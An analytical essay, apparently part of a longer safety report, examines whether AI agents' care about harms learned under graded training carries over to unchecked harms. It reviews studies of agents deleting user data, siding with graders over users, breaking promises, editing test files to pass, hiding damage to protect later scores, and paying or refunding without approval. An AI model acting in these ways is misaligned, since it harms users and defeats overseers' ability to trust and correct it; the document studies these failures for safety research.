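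The new graders will need to distinguish broken tasks from hard ones. If they reward agents too readily for stopping, agents may learn to declare hard tasks impossible, much as Composer learned to ask questions instead of writing risky code. But agents may keep working on tasks that might be impossible if the graders reward stopping only when a task is provably so. No model had solved those 198 tasks, but that doesn't prove all of them are impossible.

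OpenAI is also building environments for long tasks, in which agents should stay within their original job and permissions even when they encounter exposed passwords, new tools or persuasive messages from other agents. As with the simulated user who made conflicting edits for Codex, the developer introduces a temptation or hazard where a grader can see the response. The technical report also describes two measures relevant to third parties. OpenAI plans more training data against behavior that could cause external harm, especially when models can reach outside systems, and wants to run reward models for unsafe behavior across its reinforcement learning tasks instead of in a few special ones.

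There is some evidence that training of this kind helps over long periods. OpenAI found that its long-running model got worse at remembering instructions as its attempts went on. OpenAI reports that training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer, but doesn't say by how much. It also reports no serious circumvention of safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access. However, it had added a monitor that could pause the model mid-task, so the model's own behavior was only part of the reason.

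## Whether care learned under checking carries over to unchecked harms

Premise 4 is that care does not spread by itself from graded harms to ungraded ones. If that is wrong, gaps in graders matter much less. An agent that learned to leave a user's edits alone would also spare virtual machines, customer databases and strangers' websites, and developers would only need to penalize a decent sample of harms. In February 2026, OpenAI trained Codex models to protect users' edits, and in July users lost other data. These events can't show whether care spreads, because nobody knows how much the July model would have destroyed without the earlier training.

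### Why the largest harms depend on spread

Suppose a careless act causes a disaster once in 100,000 tries, and training contains 50,000 such tries. The chance that none of them ends in disaster is

(1 − 1/100,000)^50,000 ≈ 0.61

So in about 61 percent of training runs, even a perfect grader would find nothing to penalize. In another 30 percent, it would find exactly one disaster, alongside 49,999 tries in which the agent took the same risk without causing one. If skipping the precaution raises the pass rate by 4 percentage points, the penalty for a disaster would have to exceed 4,000 times the reward for passing before taking the precaution earned more reward on average. Group methods would also shrink a penalty of that size to roughly the weight of one or two ordinary failures.

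A larger run helps, since 100 million tries would include about 1,000 disasters, but only if the disasters can be reproduced in a sandbox. Developers can't let an agent repeatedly black out a real city to train it to avoid blackouts. They can simulate blackouts, if someone thinks to do so, but what the agent learns must still carry over to the real grid. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, lists rarity among the reasons that a fault can be present in training and go unnoticed until people use the system.

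An agent therefore has to learn to care about the worst harms mostly from milder examples, from training before reinforcement learning, or from a grader's forecasts.

### What one penalty can teach

Plaut gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee on a counter that holds only mugs and ingredients. If the robot later finds a vase there, its training data is equally consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral.

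A reward for leaving a user's edits alone is ambiguous in the same way. It fits the rules "don't destroy other people's work", "don't revert edits that appear during the task" and "don't do what the grader is looking for". An agent that follows any of the three earns the full reward, but the rules can lead to different actions when the agent finds an unfamiliar database in its way. Only the first rule clearly protects the database. The last protects it if the agent thinks somebody will check it.

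Plaut describes a well-known case from the video game CoinRun, in which an agent has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent collected it about 95 percent of the time. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still jumped gaps and dodged enemies, but it ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand wall. Its skill carried over to the new levels without the goal its designers intended.

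### Reasons to expect spread

Unlike the CoinRun agent, which started from nothing, a language model has been trained on many warnings about backups, accounts of accidents and arguments about who is to blame for them. Developers usually give it safety training as well. Such a model may pick up the rule "Don't destroy other people's work" more easily than a narrow rule about edits, because it has already learned the broader rule.

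Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, offers a more general reason. He argues that reward in policy gradient training makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation, rather than giving the agent a goal. If someone presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can, the robot has just been recognizing trash and steering toward the can, so training strengthens those habits and not a desire for the button. Training also selects for whatever goes along with reward. If the goal is always the only red object in the room, training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for reaching the goal. By the same reasoning, an agent that loses reward for wiping directories might learn to look before deleting anything.

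This makes it plausible that habits will spread, but doesn't show which ones will. An agent that earns its reward by hurrying may learn to hurry everywhere. Turner also wrote that he had not yet analyzed agents that begin as language models. This gap matters because these agents have already learned what graders are before their first episode, so they can be reasoning about the grader when a reward arrives. He also acknowledged that a broad set of tasks might favor reward-focused thinking, which is useful on all of them, over habits that help on only a few.

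OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that spread beyond the conditions in which it was rewarded. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 percent. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but as creature words became more common in those answers, they increased by nearly the same relative proportion in answers given without the instructions.

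The word "relative" matters because the rates themselves were far apart. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. Care that spread in this way might still be rare on unchecked tasks. If an agent looks before deleting 40 percent of the time on tasks where a grader checks for damage, and 1 percent of the time on other tasks, doubling both rates gives 80 percent and 2 percent.

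There are two more reasons not to rely too heavily on the goblin case. First, OpenAI found many goblins in the examples it had given GPT-5.5 to imitate, so the habit may have spread partly because the company reused its models' outputs. Second, mentioning a goblin takes no extra step, but looking before deleting does, so training may discourage looking as the habit carries over to tasks where nobody checks for damage.

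*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tested care directly. The 144 tasks come from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates the tools. Most are legitimate requests with a hidden risk. In one, a user with a nearly full disk asks the agent to free as much space as possible, and the agent has to work out that it shouldn't delete important files. Another model scores each run from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness.

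All 19 open-weight models that Plaut tested scored poorly on safety. They tended to act at the first opportunity instead of finding out more. Plaut suggests that developers' safety training may not carry over to complex agent tasks, which counts against the idea that models start out careful enough.

Plaut's own training carried over much better. He trained four of the models to prefer safer runs on half of the tasks, then tested them on the other half with a different judge from the one that scored the training runs. Safety rose sharply. He then trained the same models for helpfulness alone, expecting most of the gain to disappear, but 84 percent of it remained, measured against models trained only for helpfulness.

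So care can spread to tasks that were not in training, and it can survive later training that ignores it. But the new tasks came from the same benchmark, and the models learned from ranked pairs of runs instead of from trial and error. The models also became less helpful as they became safer, so some of what spread may have been a tendency to do less. An agent could often have scored well on both safety and helpfulness by gathering information and then offering the user clear options, but none of the training recipes led the models to do this.

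### Agents that follow the grader

A model that aims to be careful and a model that aims for a good grade behave identically as long as the grader rewards care. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tells them apart by changing what the model believes about the grader and checking whether its behavior changes to match.

Stating the grader's wishes in the prompt would not work well, because a capable model may suspect a test. Højmark and colleagues instead trained models on thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers. In one experiment, the documents for one copy of a model said that the grader prefers a compact Python construction called a list comprehension, while users prefer ordinary loops. The documents for a second copy said the reverse. If R is the share of programs that use list comprehensions, the measure is

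gap = R(grader prefers them, users don't) − R(users prefer them, grader doesn't)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The documents have to give the parties conflicting preferences, because in early trials the models inferred that all the parties wanted the same things.

The researchers applied this to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capability-focused training run with no safety training. On average over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a made-up European law. The gaps changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader.

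They then tested honesty instead of coding style. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, and breaking the promise lets it finish the job. In each case, the documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Saved version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty |
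|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version was the more honest of the two when it believed honesty would be rewarded, so it hadn't lost the ability to keep a promise. Its honesty had come to depend much more on what it thought the grader would reward. If care works the same way, an agent could pass every test for damage and still be careless when it doesn't expect to be tested.

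Such an agent acts on its beliefs about the grader, however, and those can be wrong. If it can't tell which harms are graded, it may avoid ungraded ones too. Developers could encourage this by randomly varying which kinds of damage they check for. But that protects people only while the agent believes someone might be grading, and on a user's own computer it may well believe no one is.

These results come from a single training run of a 2025 model, without the safety training a released model gets. The rise was also smaller, and the evidence mixed, on the realistic programming exercises, the evaluation closest to a coding agent's normal work. The study shows that reinforcement learning can make good behavior depend on the grader, but not how far this is true of the agents people use now.

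An agent that doesn't care about reward might still misjudge its surroundings. OpenAI has suggested that careless models sometimes mistake real settings for toy ones. If so, more penalties wouldn't help, because such an agent already tries to protect real data, but it might help to train it in containers that it can't distinguish from somebody's laptop.

### Reward in this episode or in later ones

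An agent that pursues reward might seek it only for its current attempt, or also for later attempts, including those of other copies of the same model. Researchers call the first motive on-episode reward-seeking and the second beyond-episode reward-seeking.

An agent might delete a backup that tomorrow's attempt will need. It has a reason to restore the file if it cares about tomorrow's score, but not if it cares only about its own. Restoring the file would look conscientious from outside. But an agent that cares about later scores would also have a reason to hide that it had wiped a results directory, because developers who found out might add a check that lowered later copies' scores. An agent that cares only about the current attempt has nothing to gain from a cover-up once its score is final. Neither agent has a reason to avoid taking down a small shop's website unless the outage affects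 a score it cares about.

Training could work against the longer-range motive, because an attempt that spends steps helping later attempts may score lower. But an agent in a disposable container can do little for later attempts. The reset that erases late harms also removes most of the occasions on which caring about later attempts would reduce reward, so the motive could survive training.

As Carlsmith's coin collector example illustrated, a goal learned within a time limit can extend beyond it. Training penalizes this only when it lowers reward, such as when a model with five minutes to solve a math problem spends them writing a letter urging the world to solve it someday. Models may also measure time in units other than clock time, so one that learned to finish an errand within 100 clicks hasn't learned anything definite about days or weeks.

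Carlsmith worries mainly about models that form their own long-term goals and then behave well in training to protect those goals. Developers can try to train such a goal away early by offering the model a choice between coins now and more later, and penalizing it for waiting. Once a model understands its training, it may take the coins now just to avoid being changed.

The same point is mildly encouraging for ordinary late harms. An agent that learned to care whether a website works, because broken websites reduced its reward within the episode, could still care on day three, after the episode has ended.

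### Bad habits spread too

Agents could also carry carelessness from unchecked tasks over to everything else they do. Højmark and colleagues cite *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that training a model on overt reward hacking makes it behave worse on prompts unlike those in training.

Højmark and colleagues' own experiments support the same conclusion. They ran the list-comprehension test on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had trained on programming tasks until the models learned to pass by editing the test files. For gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the average gap in favor of the grader rose from 33 percentage points before this reward-hacking training to 86 after it. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. The invented documents didn't mention test files, so the training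 had apparently taught the models more than how to edit test files.

Højmark and colleagues report, citing MacDiarmid's team among others, that a technique called inoculation prompting partly reduces this spread. The training instructions openly permit the shortcut, so a model that takes it is no longer doing something it knows its developers don't want. Højmark and colleagues also warn that undesirable generalization can still occur, and cite later work by Dubiński and colleagues on bad behavior that stays hidden until something in the context triggers it.

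The technique suggests an easy experiment on carelessness. A developer could truthfully tell the agent that everything in its container is disposable. The agent would then have permission to delete a directory there, so doing it might be less likely to teach the agent to delete things without permission. This is only a guess by analogy. The agent might also learn to look for signs that its surroundings are disposable, and OpenAI worries about agents seeing such signs where there are none.

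The analogy with reward hacking is loose for many of the harms discussed so far. A model can recognize that editing the tests is cheating, but leaving a database connection open is an oversight, and an agent that earns full marks despite one doesn't necessarily learn to disregard rules. The worry applies better when an agent skips a precaution it knows it should take, like asking a customer to confirm a return.

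### From the office to the shop

There is reason to expect care to carry over less well than skill, even in an agent with no bad motives. The command that deletes a folder of old logs is almost identical to the command that deletes the only copy of someone's results, so an agent that has mastered the first can already carry out the second. But a careful agent would stop and ask before deleting the results, while it would just go ahead and delete the logs.

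Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, turn this intuition into mathematics. Let K(Q) be the best way of controlling a system for task Q. The Lipschitz constant L is the smallest number for which

‖K(Q₁) − K(Q₂)‖ ≤ L · ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖

holds for every pair of tasks. A large L means that the right behavior can change a lot when the task changes only a little, which generally makes it harder to learn from examples. They prove that in many simple control problems, L is higher if the controller must also withstand worst-case disturbances. Under some technical conditions, it can be higher by any factor.

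They also trained a simulated quadcopter and a small language-model agent using customer-management software to copy either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. The agents copied both teachers about equally well on practiced tasks, but on new tasks they were considerably worse at copying the safe one.

Kovalenko and Redchych give the most detailed account of where care carries over and where it stops. They trained small models on examples set in a simulated office. They then tested the models on harder office tasks, with unfamiliar tools and kinds of request absent from training, and in an online shop whose tools the models had never seen. The instructions stated the same rules in all three settings, including the rule to confirm before any irreversible action. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B trained on the two basic versions of the data.

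| Setting | What the count covers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, familiar kinds of task | Unapproved irreversible actions in 498 tasks | 94 | 0 |
| Office, with new tools and requests | Safety violations per task | 0.15 | 0.003–0.004 |
| Online shop | Unapproved payments, cancellations and refunds in 547 tasks | 7 | 24–37 |

Training taught the models to ask first in the office, and there their care carried over almost completely to unchecked harms. But training weakened the habit of asking in the shop, where the trained models paid without asking in 13 to 19 of 28 purchases. The model they started from had usually asked before spending money.

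Kovalenko and Redchych's explanation is that the models had linked the habit to the names of the office tools. A label marking a tool's effects as irreversible would apply equally to emails and payments, but the models never saw the labels in the basic training. When the researchers wrote the labels into the tool descriptions and varied some of the names, unapproved actions in the shop fell from 24 to 19, which could be chance.

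Some kinds of care didn't develop even in the office. When two contacts had the same first name, no version of the model ever asked which one the user meant. One version invited the wrong person to 22 of 45 meetings. These models learned to ask for approval but not for clarification, although to a person the two seem closely related.

Teaching one kind of restraint also weakened another. The researchers trained a version to say so when it lacked the tool for a job. It then replied to nonexistent emails much less often, though it hadn't been trained on that mistake. In the shop, however, its unapproved actions rose from 24 to 42. Another version, trained to decline when the available tools looked relevant but couldn't do the job, took 64 unapproved actions. Kovalenko and Redchych think this training sharpened the decision about whether to act but displaced the confirmation that should come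 between deciding and acting.

These are small models that learned by imitation, and a larger model might well learn what a payment and a sent email have in common. But reinforcement learning can produce similar shortcuts. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports that agents trained with it learned to choose tools based on superficial cues in the prompt rather than on whether the task needed them. Agents that were better at using a tool seemed more prone to this. The shortcuts largely disappeared when the cue and the tool went together less than about 80 percent of the time, and an extra reward for using tools only when necessary removed them without hurting performance.

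That suggests varying the examples used to train care. If every file worth protecting in training is one that a simulated user has just edited, "recently edited" is a perfect cue and the agent may learn nothing else. Mixing in old files, other people's databases and edits that should be reverted would make the cue unreliable. The 80 percent figure comes from artificial datasets, so nobody should treat it as a safe threshold for a real coding agent.

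### Which version of premise 4 survives

Premise 4 is false as stated. Plaut's models were safer on tasks they had never practiced, and the office agents followed the confirmation rule when they had unfamiliar tools available. The evidence better supports a weaker version, in which care learned from graded harms often carries over to similar ungraded ones, but developers can't rely on it to carry over to harms that look different to the agent.

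How different the harms look to the agent matters most here. To a person, paying with someone's money without asking is at least as bad as sending their email without asking, and wrong for the same reason. The small models had learned not to send email without asking, but they still paid without asking. Tool names, the look of a container and guesses about who is grading can all make an agent treat two harms differently even though people would group them together. More capable models probably group harms more as people do, which should help care carry over to unchecked harms, but they are also better at working out what a grader checks, which could limit this.

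Even the weaker version gives reason to doubt that care will carry over to the rare disasters this section began with. They are the harms least like anything in training, and the milder examples meant to stand in for them come from disposable containers. Precautions against them also hardly ever change the result of a task, so reward does little to reinforce any care that does carry over.

One fallback is to train an agent to notice when it is on unfamiliar ground and ask for help, so that it needn't have learned about each harm. Plaut and his collaborators tried this in CoinRun, where the agent could hand control to a mentor. Two crude methods worked best. In one, the agent asked for help when it wasn't confident about its next move. In the other, it asked at random moments, so help became more likely the longer a level went on. Several more sophisticated ways of detecting unfamiliar situations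 did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask. Even the best results were modest, and asking at random moments worked only because running to the wrong place in CoinRun does no harm. It would help little with mistakes that can't be undone, such as wiping the wrong disk, because the agent might not ask until afterward.

Developers can measure how far care spreads in their own models. If they have graders for ten kinds of damage, they could train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat with a different kind left out each time. Comparing each result with a model trained without any of the ten penalties would show how much the care had spread. The kinds of damage that training on the other nine failed to prevent are the ones that most need their own graders.
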